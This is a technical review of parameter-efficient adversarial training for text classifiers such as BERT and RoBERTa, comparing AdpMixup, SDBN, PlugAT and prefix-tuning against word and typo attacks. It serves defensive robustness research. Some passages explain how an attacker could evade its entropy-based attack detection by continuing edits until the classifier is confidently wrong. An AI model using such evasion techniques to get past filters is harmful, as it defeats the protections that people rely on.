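$$\alpha_{\text{adv}}=\frac{H_{\text{adv}}-\min_{\text{adv}}}{\max_{\text{adv}}-\min_{\text{adv}}}.$$

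If the adversarial adapter is uncertain, the text probably doesn't resemble the attacked texts the adapter was trained on, so the clean adapter should get more weight. The final mixing ratio is the average, $\beta=(\alpha_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_{\text{adv}})/2$.

Suppose that entropy ranges from 0 to 0.693 for both adapters.

| Confidence in the predicted label | Entropy | $\alpha_{\text{clean}}$ if the clean adapter has this confidence | $\alpha_{\text{adv}}$ if the adversarial adapter has it |
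|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For an ordinary review, the clean adapter might have a confidence of 0.99 and the adversarial adapter 0.55. Then $\beta=(0.92+0.99)/2\approx0.96$, and the mixture is almost entirely the clean adapter. If an attack reverses the two confidences, $\beta=(0.01+0.08)/2\approx0.04$, and the mixture is almost entirely the adversarial adapter.

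When both adapters have the same entropy range $R$, the formula reduces to

$$\beta=\frac12+\frac{H_{\text{adv}}-H_{\text{clean}}}{2R}.$$

So only the difference between the two entropies matters. If both adapters are equally certain, $\beta$ is exactly one half, whatever they predict.

The actual ranges may be much narrower than 0.693, because an adapter is usually confident about texts it trained on. If the highest clean entropy among the 100 texts were 0.2, a new text with a confidence of 0.90 would have $\alpha_{\text{clean}}=(0.2-0.325)/0.2\approx-0.63$. Nguyen and Le don't mention restricting the ratio to between 0 and 1. Going slightly outside that range may be harmless, since Rebuffi and colleagues got marginally better results at $-0.05$ and $1.05$, but $-0.63$ is a much larger extrapolation.

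The ratio varied a lot between texts. For RoBERTa with TextFooler as the known attack, Nguyen and Le report 0.58 ± 0.39 on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, and 0.62 ± 0.36 on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer. They call the number after each ± a variance, but the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. These numbers are probably standard deviations, in which case many texts had a ratio near 0 or 1.

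### More attacks and more passes

With $m$ known attacks, there is still one clean adapter, plus an adversarial adapter for each attack. The method computes a separate ratio $\beta_l$ for each pair of clean and adversarial adapters and averages the $m$ mixtures:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\frac{\sum_{l}\beta_l}{m}\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\sum_{l}\frac{1-\beta_l}{m}\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}^{(l)}.$$

If $\beta_1=0.3$ and $\beta_2=0.7$, the clean adapter gets a weight of 0.5 and the adversarial adapters get 0.35 and 0.15. As long as the ratios stay between 0 and 1, no adversarial adapter can have a weight above $1/m$. Even if a text clearly comes from one of three known attacks, the matching adapter would make up at most a third of its module.

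The ratios also roughly indicate what kind of attack altered a text. On average over 100 texts, adapters trained on word substitutions contributed more when the test attack also changed words, and adapters trained on character edits contributed more when it changed characters.

Training and storage grow slowly because each new attack adds only one adapter, though someone still has to run the attack program over the training texts. The main drawback is the extra computation at prediction time. The classifier must run once with the clean adapter, once with each adversarial adapter to get the entropies, and once more with the mixture. That makes $m+2$ passes, or three for a single known attack, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

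To save time, Nguyen and Le suggest checking the clean adapter first and using the others only if its coefficient falls below a threshold. They tested this on 1,000 texts, assuming that 15% were attacked. With a threshold of 0.4, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%, and at most about 30% of the texts needed the full set of adapters. They estimate the running time at about $0.3m$ passes for $m$ attacks and conclude that the method can match or beat the speed of a single pass for up to three attacks. But every text still needs a pass through the clean adapter, so the average is closer to $1+0.3(m+1)$, or 1.6 passes for one attack and 2.2 for three.

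A simpler alternative would be to average the adapters' predictions, which AdpMixup already computes, and skip the last pass. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging predictions balanced clean and robust accuracy better than averaging weights. This doubled the computation in their case, but AdpMixup already does the extra computation. Nguyen and Le don't report this comparison.

### Results against known attacks

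Nguyen and Le tested BERT and RoBERTa on five two-class datasets: MRPC, QNLI, RTE, SST-2 and IMDB. Four attacks replaced words: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PS, which uses a population of 60 candidates to search for a good combination of substitutes. The character attacks were DeepWordBug and TextBugger. In each test below, the same attack program produced the adversarial training texts and the attacked test texts.

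ModelSoup averages two whole models, one trained on clean texts and one on attacked texts, and AdapterSoup averages two adapters with $\beta$ fixed at one half. The "clean only" and "adversarial only" rows appear to describe whole models, since their scores differ slightly from the earlier paper's scores for single adapters. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy on attacked texts, averaged over the five datasets and the attacks of that type.

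| Method | RoBERTa, word attacks | RoBERTa, character attacks | BERT, word attacks | BERT, character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 91.7 / 49.7 | 91.7 / 59.3 | 84.0 / 50.0 | 84.0 / 50.6 |
| Adversarial only | 55.7 / 69.8 | 53.1 / 78.7 | 61.3 / 69.2 | 50.0 / 73.2 |
| ModelSoup | 77.1 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 64.8 | 70.0 / 54.4 | 67.4 / 57.4 |
| AdapterSoup | 90.6 / 66.7 | 90.4 / 72.9 | 82.4 / 64.6 | 82.3 / 70.2 |
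| AdpMixup | 91.6 / 71.4 | 91.8 / 76.6 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.1 / 71.0 |

Two of the published averages for RoBERTa under word attacks don't match the scores for individual datasets. Averaging those scores gives 72.8% instead of 69.8% for the adversarial-only model on attacked texts, and 81.6% instead of 77.1% for ModelSoup on clean texts. The first correction matters more because AdpMixup beats the adversarial-only model on attacked texts by the published average but not by the corrected one. Nguyen and Le's statement that AdpMixup stayed below that model in every setting is therefore right only with the corrected average.

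AdpMixup kept clean accuracy within a point of the clean-only model and came close to the adversarial-only model on attacked texts. It scored higher on both kinds of text than ordinary training on the two together. But most of the improvement came from having two adapters. For RoBERTa under word attacks, a fixed average of the adapters raised accuracy on attacked texts by 17.0 points, and using the entropy rule to choose the ratio for each text added another 4.7. For BERT under character attacks, the corresponding gains were 19.6 and 0.8 points. A developer who can't run three passes per text could therefore merge the adapters once, run a single pass, and keep most of the measured gain.

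ModelSoup is a weak baseline. The original method averaged models that had all learned the same task well, but here one of the two parent models performs near chance on clean text. The mixing ratio also seems to vary. The ModelSoup scores match the earlier paper's scores for a ratio of 0.8 on MRPC with TextFooler, but for a ratio of 0.5 on SST-2.

Nguyen and Le attribute BERT's smaller gains to its larger adapters, which had a bottleneck of 256 compared with 64 for RoBERTa. Two such adapters per layer have about 9.5 million parameters in BERT-base, so the clean and adversarial versions have more room to diverge. This is plausible, but the encoder and the adapter size changed together, so the results can't separate their effects.

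### The attacked texts were fixed in advance

Nguyen and Le don't say in the final paper whether they attacked each defended model separately. In the earlier version, they describe a static evaluation. The undefended RoBERTa's scores under PWWS are identical in both versions on all five datasets, so at least some of the final results come from the same static tests.

The final paper's numbers support the same conclusion for the rest. Under a direct attack, a model's accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, because the texts it already misclassified also count as failures. The adversarial-only RoBERTa has a clean accuracy of 55.7% but scores about 70% on attacked texts, which is possible only if those texts were altered to attack a different model.

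Si and colleagues showed that a static test, which reuses saved adversarial texts, can make a model look more robust than it is. They attacked a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2 with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.29%. They then trained the same model on the same data with two new random seeds and no defence. The new models scored 41.63% and 40.91% on the texts saved from the first attack, but only 5.82% and 9.34% when TextFooler attacked them directly.

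Nguyen and Le's undefended RoBERTa scored 42.4% on the same dataset and attack, very close to Si and colleagues' static figures. This may be a coincidence, because Nguyen and Le also used stricter filters, which weaken the attack. Their TextFooler accepted substitutes only above a cosine similarity of 0.85, whereas Jin and colleagues used 0.7. It is also unclear which model the adversarial texts were made to attack. The earlier paper names RoBERTa-base, but both versions list training settings for RoBERTa-large.

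### What the adversarial adapter may have learned

A model that resists attacks should also handle clean text, and adversarial training doesn't have to destroy this ability, even without clean examples. Yang and Liu trained a prefix only on perturbed vectors, and its clean accuracy on SST-2 was still over 93%. Rebuffi and colleagues trained an image classifier only on attacked images, and it classified 76.88% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.64% after normal training. Both teams recomputed the perturbations against the current model throughout training.

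Nguyen and Le trained their adversarial-only models on a fixed set of altered texts and got very different results. On IMDB with PWWS, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on attacked reviews and 54.6% on clean ones. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to recognise traces of the attack instead of the meaning of the text, though Nguyen and Le didn't test this. For example, if the attack often replaces "perfect" with "spotless", "spotless" becomes a sign of a positive review.

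BERT may have learned a stranger shortcut on SST-2. After training on PWWS texts, it scored 82.6% on attacked sentences but only 19.3% on clean ones, far worse than guessing. SST-2 has two classes, so the true label of a successfully attacked text is always the opposite of the fooled classifier's prediction. A model trained only on successful attacks could learn that negative-looking wording means a positive review, and it would then get most clean reviews wrong.

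This can't fully explain the 82.6% score. The clean-only BERT scored 40.2% on the attacked sentences, so a model that always gave the opposite answer would score only 59.8%. Traces of the attack, such as unusual synonyms, probably account for some of the rest.

On MRPC, RoBERTa may have learned nothing about the texts. After training on TextFooler's texts, its clean accuracy was 68.4%, the same as labeling every pair a paraphrase. In the earlier paper, neither this figure nor the 68.6% accuracy on attacked pairs changed when Nguyen and Le mixed in up to 20% of the clean model's weights. A model that gives every pair the same label would produce this pattern. It would also beat the clean-only model's 51.1% on attacked pairs, even though it couldn't tell paraphrases from other pairs.

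AdpMixup scored 68.6% on those attacked pairs too, and 89.9% on clean ones. If its adversarial adapter learned similar shortcuts, the method works largely as a detector, sending clean texts to a normal classifier and attacked texts to one that exploits patterns typical of the attack. That could still be useful against an attacker who reuses old texts, but the defence would be much narrower than readers might assume from the scores.

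### Confident mistakes

An entropy-based detector fails when the clean adapter is confidently wrong. Suppose the clean adapter assigns the wrong label to an altered review with a confidence of 0.99, while the adversarial adapter assigns the right label with the same confidence. With the entropy ranges used above, the two terms are 0.92 and 0.08, so $\beta=0.5$ and the entropy rule is no better than AdapterSoup. If the adversarial adapter's confidence is only 0.90, $\beta$ rises to 0.69, and the mixture gives more weight to the clean adapter, even though its label is wrong.

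Such mistakes do occur. In the "Spotless" example from TextAttack, the classifier gave the wrong label a probability that rounded to 100%. They are less common in standard tests because, as Yin, Li and Hsieh (2022) point out in *ADDMU*, most text attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The altered texts therefore tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, where the model is uncertain. Yin and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting attacked texts depend heavily on this closeness to the boundary, and they propose testing detectors on altered texts that lie far from it. AdpMixup's entropy rule has the same dependence. An attacker could exploit it by continuing to change words after the label flips, until the clean adapter is confident in the wrong answer.

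Even attacks that stop early sometimes pass as clean, as a quarter of the attacked texts (about 38 of 150) did at the threshold of 0.4 in Nguyen and Le's time-saving test. Entropy ranges from 0 to 0.693, so a text passes at this threshold if the clean adapter's confidence is above roughly 0.85. An attacker wouldn't need to push that confidence close to 0.99.

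## Adversarial training of adapters and LoRA against typos with little data

Nguyen and Le covered misspellings by running an attack program over the training texts beforehand. Methods that only perturb word vectors, such as PlugAT, skip this step but can't produce misspellings. "Small Data Big Noise" (SDBN), a method Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, trains adapters, LoRA or bias terms on perturbed word vectors. A variant called SDBN-h also trains them on misspelled text in the same training loop. The method is designed for people who have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts. SDBN made classifiers trained on so little data noticeably more accurate, but it didn't help against typos. SDBN-h recovered about a sixth of the accuracy lost to typos, in a test that used only random typos.

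### How one wrong letter becomes three tokens

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows what it does with "natuee", a misspelling of "nature":

1. The vocabulary contains "nature", which would be a single token, but not "natuee".
2. The tokenizer therefore looks for the longest piece at the start of the word that the vocabulary does contain, which is "nat".
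3. It does the same with the remaining letters, "uee", and finds "##ue". The two signs mark a piece that continues a word.
4. One letter is left, which becomes "##e".

The typo replaces the vector for "nature" with three others. The first is the vector for "nat", an unrelated word for a supporter of national independence. Every later token also moves two places to the right.

Embedding-space training can't imitate a typo that splits "nature" into several tokens, because it only shifts the word's one vector. The misspelled text and the original have different numbers of vectors, so measuring the distance between them requires reducing each to a single vector. Cohen and colleagues plotted questions and their altered versions this way, and found that most word-level edits landed near the original while many character edits landed far away. In one of their examples, swapping two letters of "reactivate"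 produces the tokens "react", "via" and "te".

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) provides good evidence that the tokenizer is responsible. It compared four models trained in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Under character noise, the model that reads single characters kept 70% of its clean performance, while the three that read word fragments kept 49% to 55%. Under word noise, all four kept 85% to 90%. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable than those that use smaller pieces, because a typo breaks up a familiar word.

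Someone with a frozen BERT can't simply change the tokenizer, though. When *Noisy Text Data* replaced WordPiece with splitting at spaces or into short character sequences, BERT did worse, since its vocabulary contains few of the resulting pieces. So the module has to learn to handle the fragments that WordPiece makes from misspelled words.

### The worst perturbation inside a box

SDBN uses a cheaper version of the PGD search. Write $e$ for the word vectors of a text and $g=\nabla_e L$ for the gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

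$$L(e+\delta)\approx L(e)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Instead of limiting the overall length of $\delta$, SDBN limits each number separately, so that $|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$. This region is called an $\ell_\infty$ ball, although it has the shape of a box. Each term of the sum depends on only one $\delta_i$, and is largest when $\delta_i$ is at its limit and has the same sign as $g_i$. The worst perturbation is therefore

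$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad\text{which raises the loss by about}\qquad \epsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

If $g=(2,-0.5,0.1)$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, then $\delta^*=(0.01,-0.01,0.01)$ and the loss rises by about 0.026.

This one-step solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each batch, SDBN computes $g$ on the clean texts, adds $\delta^*$ to the word vectors, and updates the module on the perturbed loss alone. If that loss is lower than the clean loss, the linear approximation has failed, and SDBN reduces $\epsilon$ tenfold. The module first trains normally for 3 epochs and then adversarially for 10 to 20. A training step with LoRA took 163 milliseconds, compared with 116 for standard training, a much smaller increase than the elevenfold one that ten PGD steps caused for Yang and Liu.

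SDBN is sensitive to $\epsilon$. With BERT-base, LoRA and 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, standard training reached 66.42%. SDBN reached 67.43% with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, 72.86% with $10^{-4}$ and 63.03% with $10^{-3}$. The 72.86% also appears in the main results, so Cohen and colleagues apparently chose $\epsilon$ using the same scores they report.

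The ball they used around each text is much too small to cover realistic word-level edits, although they argue that such a ball covers them. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, a vector of 768 numbers can move by at most $10^{-4}\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.0028$, and the vectors of two different words in BERT usually lie hundreds of times further apart. Even for a text of 20 tokens, the combined movement is at most 0.012, about an eighth of the bound that Zheng and colleagues set for the same model. The plots don't show whether the ball covers such edits, because they compare whole sentences, while SDBN perturbs each token's vector. Any benefit must be indirect, for example because the loss becomes less steep around each training text.

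When Cohen and colleagues perturbed deeper layers, accuracy on Banking77 was only 6% to 7% for each of the three layers they tried. In the same comparison, perturbing word vectors gave only 57.64%, 15 points below their usual figure for what seems to be the same set-up, so some settings probably differed.

Another option is to perturb the adapter's own parameters. *Improving Text Processing via Adversarial Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wu, 2025) does this, then trains further to reduce the resulting instability. The method aims for steady performance on the task's own data, and a change to the parameters doesn't correspond to any misspelled or reworded text. *LoRA-Adv* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also combines LoRA with adversarial training to improve text classification. Two earlier methods with similar names, AdvLoRA and LoFT, are for vision tasks.

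### Why random noise mostly misses the gradient

Random noise takes even less computation because it needs no gradient. NEFTune (2023) adds uniform random noise to the word vectors during training. Cohen and colleagues argue that random noise can't replace gradient-based perturbations, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the gradient.

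If each $\delta_i$ is drawn independently and uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, then $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2/3}$. When all $n$ entries of the gradient have the same size $c$, the standard deviation is $\epsilon c\sqrt{n/3}$, while the worst perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon c n$, which is $\sqrt{3n}$ times as much. The worst perturbation is thus 48 times as strong as a typical random one for a single word vector in BERT-base, where $n=768$, and about 215 times as strong for a text of 20 tokens. The ratio is smaller if a few entries dominate the gradient.

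But this compares perturbations of equal size, and nothing prevents a developer from using much larger random noise. Cohen and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ for SDBN and don't state what scale they used for NEFTune. The linear approximation also leaves out the way in which random noise does act on average. To the next order,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(e+\delta)\approx L(e)+\frac{\epsilon^2}{6}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial e_i^2},$$

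so training on noisy vectors penalises sharp upward curvature in the loss. Chen and colleagues' experiments with soft prompts suggest that this can be nearly as useful for ordinary accuracy, because random noise gave most of the improvement that PGD did. The geometry shows that random noise is a poor way to find a model's weak points, but whether a classifier trained on it is worse has to be measured.

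### Choosing a typo by its gradient

Training on typos is older than PEFT. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes work that put TextBugger's misspellings into the training texts, and other work that used the loss to guide perturbations without adding any texts. SDBN-h combines real typos with guidance from the loss:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on the clean text $x$.
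2. Pick one of seven kinds of edit at random: delete a character, swap two neighbours, double a character, replace a character with one that sounds similar, insert a random character, substitute a Cyrillic look-alike, or change a letter's case.
3. Apply that edit at each position in turn. The question "How do I re-add a card to the app?" has 34 characters, so it gives 34 candidates.
4. Score every candidate $z$ by $\langle g,\,E(z)-E(x)\rangle$, where $E$ looks up the word vectors. This is the linear estimate of how much the edit raises the loss.
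5. Train the module on the candidate with the highest score.

Only part of each batch gets a typo, and the rest gets an FGSM perturbation. Step 4 requires no extra pass through the model, so SDBN-h takes only about 5% to 15% longer per batch than SDBN.

The estimate is least reliable for the typos that matter most, those that split a word into more tokens. If "card" becomes "c" and "rd", then $E(z)$ has one more vector than $E(x)$, and the two must be aligned before they can be subtracted. Cohen and colleagues don't explain how they did this. If they matched the vectors by position, much of the score would come from comparing each word after the typo with its neighbour. In "my card is lost", the vector for "rd" would be compared with the one for "is", and the new "is" with "lost".

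A linear estimate is also valid only for small changes, but SDBN-h was designed because these typos cause large ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this objection for a third variant, SDBN-p, which is meant for text generation. SDBN-p has a language model rewrite each training text in several ways and computes the actual loss of every rewrite. For SDBN-h, computing the actual loss of the five or ten highest-scoring typos would have been a reasonable compromise.

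*Adv-BERT* (2020) compared typos placed using gradients with randomly placed ones in film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The gradient-guided typos hurt BERT more when there were up to six, but random typos did more damage when there were seven or more. Gradients are therefore useful for placing a single typo, which is all SDBN-h needs, but they don't reliably identify the worst case.

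### Clean accuracy with less and less data

Cohen and colleagues tested adapters with a bottleneck of 16, LoRA (rank 12 in BERT) and BitFit. In a layer that computes $Wx+b$, BitFit freezes the matrix $W$ and trains only the bias $b$, without adding a module. BERT-base has about 103,000 such biases, or 0.09% of its parameters.

Banking77 has 77 classes, one for each kind of request. TREC is a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on clean texts, averaged over five runs, first with standard training and then with SDBN.

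| Dataset and module | All training data | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, adapter | 92.82 → 93.29 | 78.26 → 80.48 | 58.69 → 63.70 |
| Banking77, BitFit | 90.67 → 90.66 | 67.45 → 70.08 | 44.30 → 48.21 |
| Banking77, LoRA | 91.56 → 91.77 | 66.42 → 72.86 | 36.29 → 43.30 |
| TREC, adapter | 91.16 → 91.88 | 74.40 → 76.76 | 59.32 → 63.92 |
| TREC, BitFit | 90.20 → 89.96 | 65.68 → 69.24 | 51.96 → 56.32 |
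| TREC, LoRA | 91.44 → 92.12 | 72.20 → 74.72 | 56.04 → 61.76 |

SDBN changed scores by less than a point with all the training data and raised them by 4 to 7 points with 5% of it. Across four datasets, three modules and five training-set sizes, it improved 56 of the 60 average scores, and none of the other four fell by more than 0.24 points. So there is no sign here of the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

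The gain didn't grow on every dataset as the data shrank. On IMDB, it was between 0.6 and 1.3 points with all the reviews and between 0.6 and 1.1 with 5% of them. But 5% of IMDB is 1,250 reviews for two classes, while 5% of Banking77 is about 500 questions for 77 classes, six or seven per class. SDBN seems to help most when there are very few training examples of each class.

Adversarial training may also help because the standard modules hadn't finished learning. With 500 examples and batches of 32, an epoch has only 16 updates, so the whole run has roughly 200 to 370. A run on the full dataset has about twenty times as many. LoRA had the lowest accuracy at that size and gained the most. Cohen and colleagues made the comparison fair by giving both methods the same number of epochs, but they don't report whether longer standard training would have matched the adversarial results.

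### Corrupted words

For the tests with corrupted words, Cohen and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder, and small subsets of Banking77. They replaced, deleted or swapped words in the test questions, and report the following percentage-point gains from adding SDBN to each module.

| Module | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
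| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |

These improvements are large, and much larger than those from full fine-tuning with the same method, but every module gained more on clean questions than on corrupted ones. For LoRA, clean accuracy rose by 23.6 points and accuracy with swapped words by 17.1, so swapping words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points more than before. Across all three modules and all three corruptions, the absolute drop in accuracy from noise grew by 3 to 7 points. SDBN made the classifiers much better at the task, and part of that improvement carried over to noisy text.

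Other results fit this interpretation. When Cohen and colleagues increased the number of corruptions per question from one to five, SDBN's lead over standard training stayed about the same. With one corruption per question and 1,000 training examples, the lead was 3 to 8 points. These figures are averages over ten runs, excluding the best and the worst.

The paper opens with a graph in which accuracy on questions with swapped words falls, in some cases by more than half, as the training set shrinks below 1,000 examples. It presents this as a weakness of PEFT under noise, but most of the decline is probably due to the lack of data, since clean accuracy falls just as steeply. For LoRA on BERT, clean accuracy drops from 91.56% to 36.29% when the training set shrinks to a twentieth of its size.

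SDBN also beat NEFTune in all these word-level tests. Cohen and colleagues present those results as graphs, but give exact figures for SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage. With 500 training examples, DeBERTa-v3 answered 55.0% of clean questions exactly right after standard training, 55.0% with NEFTune and 57.8% with SDBN. With words deleted, the figures were 49.3%, 48.9% and 51.7%. SDBN's adversarial noise helped here where NEFTune's random noise didn't, but again its advantage was no larger on corrupted text than on clean text.

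### Corrupted characters

The main test for typos used BLESS, in which the model classifies the relation between two words, for example that one is a kind of the other. Cohen and colleagues trained LoRA in DeBERTa-v3 on 1,000 clean examples.

| Training | Clean | Character deleted | Characters swapped | Character doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| NEFTune | 89.08 | 61.19 | 57.22 | 69.42 |
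| SDBN | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| SDBN-h | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

SDBN gained less than half a point on any kind of typo, as one would expect if typos lie outside the ball. Random noise did no worse than adversarial noise here. SDBN-h gained between 4.0 and 6.0 points and kept clean accuracy almost unchanged. These gains are about twice the spread between runs with standard training, so they are probably real, but they are modest. Deleting a character lowered the standard model's accuracy by 29 points, and SDBN-h recovered 4.5 of them.

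BLESS is a hard case because each input has only two words, so a typo in one damages half of the input and leaves little context to recover from. A typo in a film review would usually do less harm, and SDBN-h might undo a larger or smaller share of that harm. Cohen and colleagues report these figures only for LoRA, so it is unknown whether adapters or BitFit would gain as much.

The test was also easy because its typos were made by deleting, swapping and doubling characters, which are three of the seven edits that SDBN-h trains on. There is also no comparison with a model trained on typos in random places. That training would also have broken words into fragments, and the model might have improved just as much. The results therefore support training on typos, but they don't show that choosing the worst typo adds anything.

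### Random typos against chosen ones

All of this noise is random. Cohen and colleagues measured robustness to noise with the TextAttack library, but they report no tests with TextFooler, DeepWordBug or any other attack that searches for edits that make the classifier fail.

*Adv-BERT* shows that the damage from a typo depends heavily on which word it hits. BERT labelled 92.9% of clean reviews correctly. One typo in a random place lowered this to 86.1%, and one in the word ranked most important by its gradient lowered it to 69.0%. A typo in the least important word left accuracy at 91.7%. Random typos often hit words that hardly affect the label, so a test that uses them partly measures luck. Even the gradient-chosen typo is a single guess that was not checked against the model's output. Pruthi and colleagues used an adversary that checked its edits this way, and it pushed BERT's accuracy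 below chance with one edit per review.

A bank that wants to understand customers who type carelessly can reasonably test with random typos, and SDBN-h is useful evidence for that purpose. But a spammer can retype a message until it gets past the filter. The gain of 4 to 6 points on BLESS could disappear against such an attacker, because a model that handles more of the possible typos correctly may still fail on at least one.

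## Comparison with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model

A module saves storage, but a company that can afford a separate full-size model for each task would only choose a module if it were nearly as robust. Direct comparisons have produced different results. When Yang and Liu trained all of GPT-2's weights adversarially, the model became far more robust than with an adversarially trained prefix. Zheng and colleagues found that PlugAT slightly outperformed four whole-model methods. Weak baselines may explain much of that second result, so it is still doubtful that a module can match whole-model training done well.

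### The whole-model methods

Zheng and colleagues compared PlugAT with these four methods, each of which trains all 109 million parameters of BERT-base:

- PGD updates the weights on the last perturbation of its search.
- FreeLB also uses the weight gradients from the earlier steps. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives its original settings as three steps within a bound of 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the dataset.
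- TAVAT limits the perturbation of each token separately.
- InfoBERT adds two terms based on mutual information to the training loss, to stop the model from relying on noisy details of the input.

Yang and Liu used only one whole-model method, the same ten-step PGD training that they used for the prefix.

### A prefix against all of GPT-2

The table shows Yang and Liu's results for GPT2-medium on SST-2 after adversarial training.

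| Trained weights | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 48.27 | 44.59 | 14.17 |
| Prefix | 100 | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| Prefix | 20 | 89.51 | 32.02 | 17.35 | 43.33 | 27.38 | 8.57 |

The whole model and the 100-epoch prefix have practically the same clean accuracy, but the whole model is 15 to 25 points more accurate under the four attacks that alter the sentence itself. With 1,821 test sentences, chance could account for only a few points of that gap. Stopping the prefix's training after 20 epochs narrows the gap under VIPER and SCPN, but it lowers clean accuracy by four points, and the prefix is still less accurate than the whole model in every test.

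Full fine-tuning was already more robust than prefix-tuning against most of these attacks before adversarial training, and the training widened the gap. Under PWWS, it added 23.6 points for the whole model and 13.9 for the 100-epoch prefix. Under VIPER, it added 28.8 and 6.3 points, respectively. Triggers were the exception, since adversarial training lowered the whole model's accuracy under them from 23.89% to 14.17%.

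The prefix probably saved only storage, not training time. Unless updating all the weights made each epoch many times slower, training the whole model for three epochs took an hour or two, while training the prefix took nearly 30 hours.

For lack of time, Yang and Liu ran this comparison on one dataset with one whole-model method, and they say they didn't intend to show that their framework beats robust fine-tuning. Early stopping may have favoured the whole model, because the prefix lost some of its resistance to VIPER in the later epochs. However, they trained the whole model with the perturbation settings from the prefix experiments, so settings tuned for the whole model might have widened the gap.

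With the correction at test time, the prefix scores higher under the PWWS attack than the adversarially fine-tuned whole model, but the corrected score probably comes from a static evaluation.

### PlugAT against four whole-model methods

Zheng and colleagues attacked each defended BERT the same way. Each cell gives the result for SST-2, then for IMDB, and the last column gives training speed as a multiple of PGD's.

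| Method | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.9 / 94.6 | 16.5 / 34.5 | 11.8 / 28.6 | 43.4 / 43.5 | 1 / 1 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 / 94.7 | 14.4 / 27.2 | 10.2 / 22.6 | 42.4 / 36.0 | 2.1 / 3.4 |
| TAVAT | 93.1 / 94.3 | 13.5 / 21.2 | 9.9 / 17.6 | 38.5 / 32.9 | 2.8 / 4.1 |
| InfoBERT | 92.1 / 95.2 | 18.3 / 32.4 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 40.3 / 43.6 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
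| PlugAT | 92.6 / 93.9 | 20.8 / 36.1 | 15.6 / 32.8 | 41.8 / 44.7 | 4.1 / 6.1 |

PlugAT has the highest accuracy under attack in five of the six comparisons. PGD and FreeLB are both more accurate under TextBugger on SST-2, and PlugAT's clean accuracy on IMDB is the lowest of the five methods.

Many of its leads are too small to be sure of. If two models classify shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ attacked texts correctly, the standard error of the difference is about

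$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Zheng and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with TextFooler. PlugAT's lead over PGD was 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance, since $p_1=0.361$ and $p_2=0.345$ give a standard error of 2.1 points. On the 872 sentences of SST-2, PlugAT led PGD by 4.3 points, a little more than twice the standard error of 1.9, but it led InfoBERT by only 2.5 points, about 1.3 standard errors.

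The formula treats the two sets of texts as independent, which overstates the error somewhat if both models faced the same texts. It also leaves out variation between training runs. When Raman and colleagues trained whole-model defences with three random seeds each, the standard deviation under TextFooler ranged from 0.3 to 2.2 points. Zheng and colleagues report only one figure per method. Averaged over the six comparisons, PlugAT leads PGD by about 2.3 points and InfoBERT by about 2.8. This is reasonable evidence that PlugAT did no worse than these baselines, but not that it did better.

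PlugAT's speed advantage is clearer. It trained 4.1 times as fast as PGD on SST-2 and 6.1 times as fast on IMDB. Freezing the weights can't explain all of this speedup, since FreeLB and TAVAT also trained much faster than PGD while updating the whole model. PlugAT was about twice as fast as FreeLB on SST-2 and 1.8 times as fast on IMDB. It saves time because the backward pass can skip the gradients for frozen weights, and because a module attached to an already trained classifier doesn't have to learn the task.

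### Two adapters against one model trained on both kinds of text

Nguyen and Le compared AdpMixup with AdvTrain, a single model trained on clean and attacked texts together. With RoBERTa and word attacks, AdpMixup scored 91.6% on clean texts and 71.4% on attacked ones, while AdvTrain scored 89.8% and 65.6%. In the other settings, AdpMixup led on attacked texts by 5.0 points for RoBERTa with character attacks, 5.3 for BERT with word attacks and 4.1 for BERT with character attacks.

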